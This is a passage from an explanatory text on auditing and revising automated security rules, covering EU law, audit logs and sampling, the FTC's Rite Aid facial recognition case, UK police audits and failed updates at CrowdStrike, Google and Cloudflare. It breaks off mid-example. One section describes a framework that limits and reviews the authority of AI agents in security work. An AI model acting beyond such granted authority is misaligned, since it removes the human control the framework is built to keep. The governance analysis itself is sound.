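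Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 Directive requires management bodies to approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of these bodies must take training, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if the organisation breaks the directive's cybersecurity rules. For the most important organisations, authorities can also seek a temporary ban on a chief executive managing the organisation if they fail to fix serious problems. The board of an EU hospital therefore couldn't leave automatic lockouts entirely to the security team.

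NIS2 exists to keep networks and services secure, so a board that approved an aggressive lockout rule might satisfy the directive while treating staff unfairly, as long as the rule was proportionate to the risk and didn't disrupt care too badly. The directive excludes police forces and most small companies. British organisations follow separate UK rules.

The table shows how the three EU laws would probably treat some common systems. Details of a particular case could change the answer.

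| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR? | Board duties under NIS2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed login hours at a hospital | No, because the rule infers nothing | Rarely, because the effect is small | Yes |
| Malware blocking and alert triage at a hospital | No, if used only for cybersecurity | Rarely | Yes |
| Face recognition at an office door | No, because employees take part actively | Rarely | Only if the company is in a covered sector |
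| Face matching against a shop's watchlist | Yes | Not if staff genuinely decide | Usually not |
| Fraud screening at a bank | No | Yes, if it blocks a customer with serious effects and no real review | Banks follow a separate EU law, which also makes the board responsible |
| Gun detection at a school | Probably not, because it identifies objects | Not if staff decide whether to call the police | Usually not |

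A system outside all three laws can still cause serious harm, as it did when a pupil was handcuffed at Kenwood. Such a system is still subject to other laws, including those on negligence, discrimination and employment and the rest of data protection law. But these laws mostly help people after they have been harmed, and few require anyone to decide in advance who will be accountable for the software.

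## Auditing decisions and the rules behind them

The hospital's policy owner can't explain a lockout or judge how common such mistakes are without reliable records and someone to examine them. In an audit, someone who did not make the decisions systematically checks whether the decisions and rules meet a stated standard. Auditors of security software need to check both whether the system followed its rule and whether the rule is still lawful and acceptable.

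### Passing one audit and failing the other

Suppose a supermarket's cameras alert staff to any customer who matches a watchlist photograph with a score above 93%. An auditor examines 1,000 alerts and finds that the system followed its rule. Every match scored above 93%, two trained people checked each face, and the software deleted other customers' data on time.

Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026) reports that Erie County, in the US, has banned private businesses from collecting biometric data, after the supermarket chain Wegmans used facial recognition. If that ban covers the shop, the shop is breaking the law each time it scans a face. The auditor could examine another 10,000 alerts without discovering this, because nothing is wrong with the alerts themselves.

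A system can also apply a sound rule incorrectly. A hospital might let payroll staff open personnel files until 22:00, while a server set to the wrong time zone refuses them access from 21:00. An engineer can correct the clock, but if the rule itself were at fault, only the policy owner could withdraw it.

Auditors should compare decisions with the policy owner's written policy as well as with the code. If they checked only against the code, they would miss any mistake made in translating the policy into code, because the decisions would still match the faulty code.

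Whether a rule is acceptable is harder to audit than whether it is lawful, because no text settles the question. An auditor can look for signs that norms have changed, such as complaints and workarounds, and interview the people the rule affects. If they disagree about whether it is acceptable, the auditor should report the disagreement to the policy owner and not try to settle it.

### What a log must contain

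The table lists what a log would need to contain about the pharmacist whose account the hospital locked on a Saturday night. The details are invented.

| Entry | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New phone, usual city, 21:14 | Whether the software had the right facts |
| Rule version | Lock above 90 if an analyst approves, adopted 3 March | Whether the rule then in force allowed the lock |
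| Model version | Vendor's update of 12 June | Whether an update had changed the scores |
| Output | Score of 96, lock recommended | Whether the software applied the rule |
| Reviewer | Analyst 14 | Whether this person had the training and authority |
| Reason | Left blank | Whether the reviewer had any evidence beyond the score |
| Time taken | 11 seconds | Whether the reviewer could have read the alert |
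| Legal basis | The legal provision and policy clause relied on, as they stood that day | Whether the lock was lawful at the time |

If a log records the legal basis for each decision and a court later rejects a hospital's reading of the law, staff can find every decision that relied on that reading. An engineer designing the log may well leave the legal basis out, because the software can lock an account without it.

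The EU AI Act requires part of such a log for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. For uses such as face matching, these duties start in December 2027.

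That minimum for biometric systems doesn't include the reviewer's reason, the time taken or the legal basis. It also covers only inputs that produced a match, so an auditor couldn't use those records to look for people the system missed. Six months is also short, because court challenges can take much longer. The High Court ruled on London's facial recognition policy 26 months after officers stopped Shaun Thompson.

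Keeping all the records for years would threaten privacy because they include face data. A shop could instead keep scores, rule versions and outcomes for several years, delete the face data quickly, and use volunteers to measure missed matches.

### Random samples

An auditor who can't examine every decision can take a random sample:

1. List all the decisions in a period, including those in which the software did nothing.
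2. Separate flagged cases from unflagged ones and sample each group.
3. Let a program choose the cases at random, so that managers can't steer the auditor towards good ones.
4. Judge each case before looking at the software's answer, using evidence that the software didn't have.
5. Calculate the error rate and how far it could differ from the true rate.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random access decisions and finds no errors. The true error rate, p, could still be above zero. If it were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound near 1%:

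`(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099`

If an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. For a hospital whose software makes 400,000 access decisions a year, nearly 4,000 could be wrong even if a sample of 300 contains no errors. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound doubles.

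Flagged cases need their own sample because they are rare. The hospital's intrusion detector produces about 1,100 alerts from a million events a day, so a sample of 300 from all events would probably include no alerts. Sampling unflagged events can uncover common problems, such as staff who routinely open their neighbours' records, but it is nearly useless for finding missed attacks. If the detector misses one attack a day, a sample of 300 unflagged events has about a 0.03% chance of including it. To measure misses, the hospital has to stage harmless attacks and count how many the detector catches.

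Measuring error rates by group takes larger samples still. If only 30 of the 300 cases concern Black women, finding no errors among them only rules out an error rate above about 10%. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2% needs about 2,300 cases from each group. The auditor must also count how many innocent people in each group the system scanned. If half of a shop's false alerts concern Black customers, whether the system treats them worse depends on how many of the shop's customers are Black.

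### Planted test cases

Auditors can use planted cases to measure how well reviewers catch the software's mistakes. They mix alerts with known answers, such as photographs of two people who look alike, into the normal queue. Some should be true matches, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Before the test starts, someone must make sure that no planted alert can lead staff to approach a real customer. Anthropic used planted cases in its study of dangerous commands.

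If guards reject 48 of 60 planted false matches, their success rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 68% to 88%. Managers can tell guards that some alerts are tests. The guards may then check every alert more carefully, which is a benefit, but the result would no longer show how they work without tests.

### Overrides and appeals

An override occurs when a reviewer rejects the software's recommendation. Auditors can count overrides by reviewer, rule and watchlist entry. Many overrides of one entry suggest a bad photograph, and a sudden rise after a vendor's update suggests that the update changed the software's behavior. A rate near zero could mean that the software is usually right or that reviewers accept its recommendations without checking them, so auditors should compare the rate with the results of planted cases.

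Appeals reveal mistakes that reviewers missed, but only when the people affected know about the decision and think a complaint is worth the effort. Suppose the hospital locks 5,000 accounts in a year, 40 people appeal and 30 of them win. The 75% success rate overstates the error rate for all lockouts, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Dividing the 30 successes by all 5,000 lockouts gives 0.6%, which may be too low because others who were wrongly locked out may have just waited for their access to return. To estimate the error rate, the auditor has to sample the lockouts that nobody appealed.

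### Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. The FTC said the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of people, and managers told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

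The FTC's complaint (2023) alleges that Rite Aid didn't test the software's accuracy before using it, measure false positives during its pilot, or test regularly afterwards. It also never checked whether accuracy varied by race or sex. The first supplier's contract disclaimed any responsibility for mistaken identifications. When Rite Aid changed suppliers, it again didn't ask for test results.

Rite Aid's second system let staff record whether a match was wrong, and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. From December 2019 to July 2020, they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. The remaining third included thousands of false positives, but an error rate calculated from those alerts would be unreliable because staff didn't choose at random which ones to record. Shops in the New Zealand supermarket trial left similar gaps in their records on a smaller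 scale.

Even so, an auditor could have found serious faults from the times, places and outcomes in the company's data, without comparing a single pair of faces:

- One watchlist image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days.
- More than 2,000 alerts occurred so soon after another alert for the same image, in a distant place, that one person could hardly have caused both.
- An image from a shop in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these and labelled every one a bad match.
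- When the instruction was to observe a customer or offer service, staff more often recorded asking the person to leave than observing them.

According to the complaint, Rite Aid staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Customers in those areas would therefore have been scanned more even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

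The first audit question would have identified staff who ignored the company's instructions. But the system would have been unacceptable even if staff had followed them perfectly, since they were usually told to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The FTC relied on a general ban on unfair business practices, not on a specific rule about facial recognition. To anticipate the FTC's case, an auditor would have needed to ask how a false match affected a customer. An internal presentation supporting the programme's expansion listed "media attention and customer acceptance" as the only risk.

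Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It told The Record that it disagreed with them and that they concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of shops.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any software derived from them. Before using any other biometric security system on customers, or facial recognition after the ban, Rite Aid would have to set up a monitoring programme. Among other things, it would have to:

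- test the system before use and at least every 12 months, in realistic conditions and with consenting volunteers
- measure differences in error rates by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability
- record, for each result, any finding that it was wrong and any action staff took
- review staff members' actions at least once a year
- review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any image linked to two or more wrong results
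- acknowledge each complaint within seven days and give a written answer within another 30.

Rite Aid would also have to tell customers when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them, unless safety or the nature of the incident prevented this. This is important for an audit of appeals because the company had instructed employees not to reveal the technology to customers, so people wrongly accused of theft had little chance of knowing that software was involved.

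Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when a federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 23 February 2024. The company filed again in May 2025. *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025) reports that its last 89 shops closed that autumn. The order's ban on facial recognition still had years to run, so Rite Aid's experience can't show whether the required tests would have made the technology safe to use again.

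### Audits of British police

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on police facial recognition in August 2026. It had audited five forces, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The forces complied better when using live cameras than when searching databases with recorded images, but the ICO concluded that the forces still needed to make significant improvements. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports inconsistent compliance and gaps in oversight, training and records. Compliance may have been better with live cameras because they have attracted years of lawsuits and protests, while officers search databases out of public view.

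The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) explains that Essex Police had identified possible accuracy and bias risks in its live facial recognition cameras before the ICO arrived, and had paused their use. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that academics had found the system significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities.

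According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Essex Police's cameras correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist at the force's usual threshold, and wrong identifications were extremely rare. However, the system was more likely to correctly identify men and Black participants. An auditor who measured only false alerts might have missed this disparity and passed the system.

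It is less obvious whom this disparity wrongs, because someone who belongs on a watchlist has no strong claim to walk past the camera unnoticed. But if two people are wanted for the same offence and the Black suspect is more likely to be caught, the police are enforcing the law unequally. Victims also lose out when the system misses the other suspect.

### Internal and independent auditors

Internal auditors know the system, can see its logs every day and can act before an outside body can arrange a visit. But their jobs may depend on the managers who chose the system. Rite Aid's presentation illustrates what can happen when the people assessing a project's risks want it to grow. Essex shows that an organisation can also commission or accept unwelcome findings about itself.

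Independent auditors have less reason to protect the project, but they may see only what the organisation agrees to show them. South Wales and Gwent Police consented to the ICO's first facial recognition audit, in 2025, and agreed its scope beforehand, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The ICO found the results encouraging but warned that they did not amount to approval for every force (ICO, 2025).

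An outside regulator can also be unaware of a serious fault for a long time. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software for searching the Police National Database produced more false positives for some groups. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator learned of this only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Forces run an estimated 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. At that rate, they would have run about 350,000 searches in those 14 months.

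The FTC's order against Rite Aid uses both internal and outside audits, but for different risks. It requires outside assessments of the company's data security, while the company would assess its own biometric systems and report to its board each year. Customers would probably have been safer with an outside check on both. Internal staff could sensibly sample decisions every week, with an outside auditor drawing a separate sample from the original logs once or twice a year. The outside auditor should also see earlier test results and be free to publish, because a summary written by the organisation may omit cases that reflect badly on it. The policy owner then has to act on both sets of findings.

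### Software that checks compliance

Software could audit far more decisions than people can. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a law into a program and runs cases through it. For each provision, GPT-5 writes a checklist of factual questions and code that tests whether the provision applies and whether someone has complied with it. A language model scores the code and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. For each case, the system expands the questions to cover who acted, what they did, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers them, and the program uses the answers to determine which provisions the case violates.

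The questions about time can catch violations that a language model would otherwise miss. In one South Korean case, an agency gave 24 companies 170 million facial images to process in June 2020, but disclosed the arrangement on its website only in October 2021. A language model working without the program identified the disclosure and found no violation. Code-as-Auditor checked whether the agency had disclosed the arrangement in June 2020, and found a violation.

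Kim and colleagues tested the system on cases under three laws. They report recall (the share of real violations that the system found) and F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported violations that were real). The precision figures below are calculated from recall and F1.

| Law | Recall | Precision (approximate) | F1 | F1 of the next-best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 84.5% | 98% | 90.7 | 87.6 |
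| GDPR | 74.7% | 52% | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| South Korean privacy law | 80.0% | 42% | 55.3 | 43.0 |

The Korean results are probably the best guide to real audits, because they come from 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator. The system found four fifths of the violations, but more than half of those it reported did not match the regulator's findings. It could help a human auditor decide where to look, but it would be unfair to penalise anyone based only on its output. The test was still easier than a real audit because GPT-5 had condensed each decision into a short summary, which may have left out facts that were confusing or hard to spot.

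Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their checks show the code is well formed, but not that it preserves the law's meaning. More checking didn't necessarily help. The F1 score on Korean cases fell by 16.3 points when the limit rose from ten rounds to 14.

An audit program, like Prose2Policy's tests, can contain the same mistakes as the rule it checks, especially if the same model writes both. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, all four models missed more outdated standards when they received the same faulty register. A lawyer who reads the original statute before seeing the generated code provides a more independent check.

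Missing records can also make an organisation look better than it is. When a case contains no evidence on a question, Code-as-Auditor leaves the answer open and generally doesn't report a violation, because the burden of proof lies with the accuser. That is reasonable for a regulator deciding whether to punish someone, but in an internal audit it could reward a company like Rite Aid for leaving outcomes blank. Kim and colleagues suggest having a person review the unanswered questions. The organisation can also test the software auditor as it tests its guards, by planting known violations, including some with the crucial record missing.

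## Organising the revision of policy

An audit can establish that a rule is unlawful or that people no longer accept it, but the software keeps enforcing the rule until somebody replaces it. Without an agreed procedure, the finding may go unaddressed for months, or an engineer may change the rule in an afternoon and nobody else will know why until the new rule locks out the wrong people.

### The revision cycle

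Suppose a new law on flexible working leads the hospital to revise the hours when payroll staff may open personnel files. The table shows one way to divide the work, though no standard prescribes this exact division.

| Step | What happens | Who approves it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A lawyer reports the new statute | Nobody, since anyone may raise a trigger | The date, the source and the rule in question |
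| Ownership | The policy owner decides whether to open a revision | Policy owner | Her decision, her reasons and a deadline |
| Legal and ethical review | A lawyer sets out what the law allows, and a second reviewer asks who would gain and lose | Lawyer, on legality only | Both opinions, with any objections |
| Drafting | The owner writes the new policy and an engineer turns it into code | Policy owner | The sentence and the code, side by side |
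| Testing | The engineer reruns past logins through the new rule | Someone who did not write it | Every login whose result changed |
| Staged release | The new rule applies to a few clerks first, then to all | Policy owner | A start date for each group |
| Monitoring | Staff count refusals, complaints and misuse | Policy owner | The figures and any corrections |
| Withdrawal | The owner ends the rule | Policy owner, or the engineer on call in an emergency | The end date, the reason and the old version |

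Anyone should be able to request a review of a rule, because the people it affects often notice a problem first. The rule's owner should have to answer each request by a deadline, or those from junior staff will probably be ignored.

The lawyer can reject a draft that breaks the law, but the owner chooses among the lawful drafts. The ethical reviewer, perhaps someone from outside both security and payroll, has no veto. However, the owner must answer the reviewer's objections in writing, so that an auditor can later see whether the owner considered them.

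Someone other than the rule's author should approve a test, because the author may repeat the same misreading. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to companies that handle payment cards, similarly recommends that the people who approve the connections a network allows be independent of those who manage its settings. It also calls for someone with enough authority and knowledge to approve each change beforehand, and for staff to verify afterwards that the change works as expected.

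Stopping a new rule should be easier than starting one. The engineer on call can restore the previous rule without approval, but only the owner can release the new one again. If restoring the previous rule would break the law, the owner has to choose a different fallback before releasing the new one.

The hospital should also keep copies of withdrawn rules, because someone may complain about a refused login long after the rule that caused it was withdrawn. Routine updates that the owner has authorised in advance, such as copying a new figure from a statute, can skip most of these steps.

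### Calendar reviews, event triggers and expiry dates

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024), a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, advises organisations to review and update their policy "to reflect changes in requirements, threats, technology, and organizational mission". A new statute is a change in requirements, but the list does not include social norms, so an organisation that follows the list literally might act on a change in norms only after the change becomes law.

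The payment card standard is more specific about timing and requires companies to review the settings of their firewalls and similar controls at least once every six months, and to remove or update any that no longer have a business justification. The PCI Security Standards Council advises companies to update some other security policy documents as soon as possible after a change, rather than only on a periodic cycle.

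The six-monthly review is meant to ensure that a network permits only authorised connections that the business still needs. It is therefore good at finding rules that are too lax, such as an opening for a supplier who stopped working for the company last year. But a rule that blocks people without good reason could pass every review, because nobody has to justify a refusal. To catch such rules, reviewers would also have to ask whom each block affects and what would happen without it.

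The council has mapped its standard to the NIST framework (Malone, 2026, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*). This mapping may help companies plan one review for both.

A calendar review has a predictable delay. If laws change at random times, a six-monthly review catches a change after about 13 weeks on average and 26 at worst. An event trigger can start a revision within days, but only if somebody notices the event. Suppose that a company notices 70% of relevant changes within a week. If it relies on triggers alone, it may never notice the other 30%. If it also holds a review every six months, and the review catches whatever the triggers missed, the average delay is:

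`0.7 × 1 week + 0.3 × 13 weeks = 4.6 weeks`

The 70% is invented, but a company that uses both methods will generally do better than one that relies on either.

The weakness of both reviews and triggers is that the old rule stays in force if nobody makes a decision. An expiry date ends the rule unless its owner renews it. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) applies this idea to the authority that organisations give AI agents in security work. He cites a 2026 survey by the training company SANS in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

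The matrix is a table with one row for each kind of work. A row records how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, which actions a person must approve or can reverse, what harm remains possible, and what reopens the decision. The last of these includes an expiry date. One of Zeltser's sample rows concerns old firewall rules:

- **Authority:** the AI may turn off a rule that nobody has used for 90 days, but an engineer must approve permanent deletion.
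- **Accountable person:** the network security lead.
- **Remaining risk:** the AI might turn off a rule that an application needs, so staff keep the old rule and can restore it.
- **Trigger:** one outage caused by the clean-up ends the AI's power to act alone. Two quarters without a problem are grounds for giving it more.
- **Expiry:** six months.

When a row expires, the AI can keep working, but a person must approve every action until the accountable person renews the row. Zeltser intends this to be inconvenient so that the accountable person renews it promptly. This would work for a monthly clean-up of firewall rules, but it would be risky for a hospital that gets 1,100 alerts a day, because three analysts can't review them all properly and might approve everything to clear the queue. A system that busy needs a warning well before the expiry date and a deputy who can renew the row.

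Expiry also fails if owners renew everything out of habit. Zeltser suggests counting overdue renewals, renewals without recorded evidence, and the time between a trigger and the resulting change in the software. He would also reopen a decision when the AI's model changes significantly, since the AI earned its authority under the old one. In a shorter account for SANS, he gives another possible trigger: an agent that deletes phishing emails removes two legitimate messages in a quarter.

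An ordinary security rule can have an expiry date too, but its owner has to write a fallback at the same time as the rule. Without one, the network is open to attackers when a rule that blocks them lapses, and people may lose access they rely on when a permission lapses.

### Noticing a change in norms

To notice a change in a social norm, the organisation has to look for signs in what people do and say about its rules.

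Complaints are more useful if staff sort them by what the person objects to. A shopper who says "you stopped the wrong woman" is reporting an error, while one who says "you shouldn't scan anybody's face" is disputing the policy and won't be satisfied by better matching. A rise in complaints about the policy may mean that norms have changed, or only that a newspaper has told more shoppers about the cameras. If software sorts the complaints, a person should check a sample. Zeltser recommends a similar weekly check when an AI closes duplicate reports from security researchers, since it might close a genuine report by mistake.

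Appeals and exceptions show how the organisation's own staff see a rule. Suppose payroll clerks asked for access outside working hours 12 times in January and 60 times in June, and their managers agreed nearly every time. The managers seem to have accepted evening work, even though the written policy still treats it as suspicious. The owner should ask some of them why they agreed, because they may have been approving requests without reading them.

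Staff who operate a system see problems that never lead to a complaint. A guard may notice that regular customers have started avoiding the entrance with the camera, or an analyst may feel uneasy about reading pupils' private messages. They will report this only if it doesn't count against them, so they need a route to the policy owner that bypasses the manager who chose the system. Workarounds are also evidence that a policy may need revising. If nurses share a password to reach patients' records, the access rule probably doesn't fit their work, though sharing passwords may still be a bad solution.

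All these signs come from people who know about the system and have the confidence to object. Rite Aid told staff not to mention its facial recognition, so customers could hardly complain about it. An organisation can reach people who would not otherwise complain through a panel that meets once or twice a year and includes some of those the system affects. A supermarket's panel might include shoppers chosen at random, a few people whom staff had wrongly stopped, and shop workers who have faced violence. The supermarket should pay them for their time, show them the error figures and ask about particular decisions, such as how long a name should stay on the watchlist.

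A panel needs some influence to be worth joining. Ofqual's advisers had no power over its grading algorithm in 2020. A panel can have influence without a veto if the policy owner must publish the panel's advice and explain any decision to reject it.

### Who gets a say

The people a rule burdens and the people it protects both have a claim to be heard. In a supermarket, these groups only partly overlap. A cashier who has been punched gains a lot from the cameras and has little to fear from a false match, while a shopper who resembles someone on the watchlist risks a false match and may gain nothing.

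The groups also differ in how easily they can reach the person who decides. A campaign can send a company 5,000 identical emails in a day. A policy owner who changed the rule for that reason alone would be rewarding the campaign for being well organised, and a rival campaign could reverse the change the following month. She would do better to treat the emails as one argument, which may be a good one, and find out separately how many people share it. A survey of a random sample is better for that than a public consultation, because people choose whether to answer a consultation. The consultation may still give her reasons that the survey questions did not cover.

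The most vocal group may be inside the organisation. British police chiefs ordered a higher face-match threshold and later reversed the order. Before the reversal, forces that were losing leads could argue their case directly to the chiefs, while the Black women in the custody database, who faced the highest risk of a false match, did not know that anyone was making the decision. The forces may have been right about the value of the leads, but the chiefs needed to hear from both sides before they could weigh that value against the risk of false matches.

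Even a fair vote of all shoppers may well approve a rule that puts nearly all of its burden on 2% of them. The policy owner therefore has to consider how much each group stands to lose as well as its size. Discrimination law also limits what she can impose on a minority, even with majority support. Where serious disagreement remains, giving the rule a short expiry date at least guarantees the losing side another hearing.

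### Three updates that failed

An organisation that has decided on a new rule will want to apply it quickly, especially if the old one is unlawful or lets attackers in. Three technology companies have described what can happen when a change reaches every computer at once.

CrowdStrike sells attack-detection software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out two new detection rules, and computers that received them began to crash. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), rules of this type could test 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st, so the program never had to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing 21st piece, went past the end of its data and crashed.

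CrowdStrike had run manual and automated tests on this type of rule, but those tests also accepted anything in the 21st field. Its validator, a program that checks new rules, wrongly assumed that all 21 values would be present. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that the company trusted the validator and the success of earlier rules, four of which had worked since the spring. That success was weak evidence because none of those rules had used the faulty part of the program. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were back online.

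A faulty policy triggered Google's failure. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new quota check on 29 May 2025 and released the code region by region. The code did nothing until a policy used it. On 12 June somebody entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks and crashed everywhere.

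Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had already built an off switch for this part of the program, and finished applying it within 40 minutes of the start of the incident. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded their shared database. Google said that a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code for a few users at a time, would have exposed the fault in its test environment. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions this claim, since the fault had stayed hidden for two weeks in real use. The doubt seems fair, because releasing the code more slowly would not have revealed the fault unless the testers had also tried a policy with blank fields.

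Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, sends its network a file every few minutes that helps a model distinguish human visitors from bots. On 18 November 2025 engineers changed some database permissions. The change wasn't meant to affect the filter, but it filled the file with duplicate entries and took it over a limit of 200. The software that routes traffic then failed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages for about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers at first suspected an attack, because the system alternated between producing good and bad files and so kept recovering and failing again.

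Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, although neither the site owners nor Cloudflare had changed a rule. To find out why its system has started refusing people, an organisation therefore needs to check the data a rule uses as well as the rule's wording.

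CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release for its detection rules. A new rule goes to a small test group, then to progressively larger groups, with time to watch for problems before each step. Customers can also choose where and when they receive updates, so a hospital could update office laptops first and ward computers last. Google also promised to release policy data gradually. These are the companies' own accounts, but they contain enough embarrassing detail to be fairly believable.

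### Staged release during an attack

Security companies had a reason to send these files everywhere at once. Cloudflare considers it critical to update its bot data "frequently and rapidly" because attackers change tactics quickly. In December 2025 it responded to a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, that could let attackers run their own programs on a site's server. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that it deployed a blocking rule on 2 December and renamed it the next day to identify the flaw. The new name will help a later reviewer see why the rule exists and whether anyone still needs it, though it blocked no extra attacks.

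The same effort caused another outage on 5 December. Engineers were gradually releasing a change that let the filter examine larger requests. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they turned the tool off through a separate system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds. The company had been reviewing that system since November and had not finished. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, turning the tool off triggered an old error in the code. Sites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of that type, so emergency off switches evidently need as much testing as the rules they stop.

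A rough calculation shows how to weigh the two risks. Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 computers and an attack is compromising ten of them an hour. A new rule would stop the attack, but there is a 1 in 500 chance that the rule crashes every computer it reaches. The group could release it to all computers immediately, or to 1% for the first hour, 10% for the second, 50% for the third and then the rest.

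- Expected crashes with immediate release: 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20
- Expected crashes with staged release, if staff notice a fault within the first hour: 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2
- Extra computers lost to the attack during staged release: 10 × (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 24

On these invented figures, the two methods lose about the same number of computers on average. But the hospitals could manage without 24 computers, whereas losing all 10,000 at once might close their emergency departments. That favours staged release unless the attack is spreading much faster than assumed here.

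The first stage can also be far shorter than an hour, so an urgent threat justifies shortening the trial but seldom skipping it. In December, Cloudflare's automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the faulty change. In November, a test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors reached customers. If the hospital group tried the rule on 1% of its computers for ten minutes before releasing it to the rest, it would lose only about two extra computers to the attack and still avoid most crashes of this kind.

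Ten minutes is too short to find out whether a rule treats people fairly. A rule that wrongly accuses people does not crash computers, so software that monitors the computers' health will show no problem. Staff would have to track the number of people blocked, the results for different groups, and complaints, which may take weeks to arrive.

The owner must also decide what happens when a check fails. Google and Cloudflare plan to let more traffic through, which engineers call failing open. This is sensible for a quota check, since the worst result may be that a customer exceeds the quota. But if the system that protects patients' records failed open, anyone on the network might read them. Cloudflare says it will probably let customers choose whether some services fail open. A hospital might reasonably allow access to records in its emergency department while keeping personnel files closed.

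### Emergency rules that lapse

In an emergency there may be no time for legal review or a panel. A rule written in ten minutes can still be reasonable, but the organisation may forget it once the danger has passed. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised during it, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether there was a plan to undo them or they had become permanent.

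An emergency rule is safer if it ends automatically unless someone confirms it. For a hospital, the terms might be:

1. The security lead on duty may issue the rule alone, but only to block or disconnect. It may not report anybody to the police or suspend staff.
2. It lasts 72 hours. The software warns the policy owner and her deputy a day before it ends.
3. Either of them may extend it once, for a week, after recording what the rule has blocked and why the threat continues.
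4. After that, it ends or goes through the full revision cycle.

Someone other than the person who issued the rule should confirm it, because the issuer may be reluctant to admit that it wasn't needed. The limit on extensions prevents the owner from renewing a rule every week for years without a legal review.

A rule could lapse during an attack because both the owner and her deputy are unreachable. To reduce this risk, the hospital can add a third person who can confirm the rule. It should also keep the expiry time private so that attackers can't wait for it. Some risk remains, so where a lapse could endanger patients, the software could switch to a narrower block instead of removing the block altogether. The payment card standard, by contrast, sets time limits on switching protection off. Managers may let someone disable a laptop's security controls only for a specific purpose and a limited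 period.

### One revision from start to finish

The following case is invented, but it uses the conflict described earlier between automatic police reports and good-faith security research. An American company runs an online shop. Its software watches for scans of its ports, the numbered points at which a computer accepts connections, and enforces this rule:

```
if a source scans more than 100 ports in 10 minutes:
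    block the source for 30 days
    report the source to the police
```

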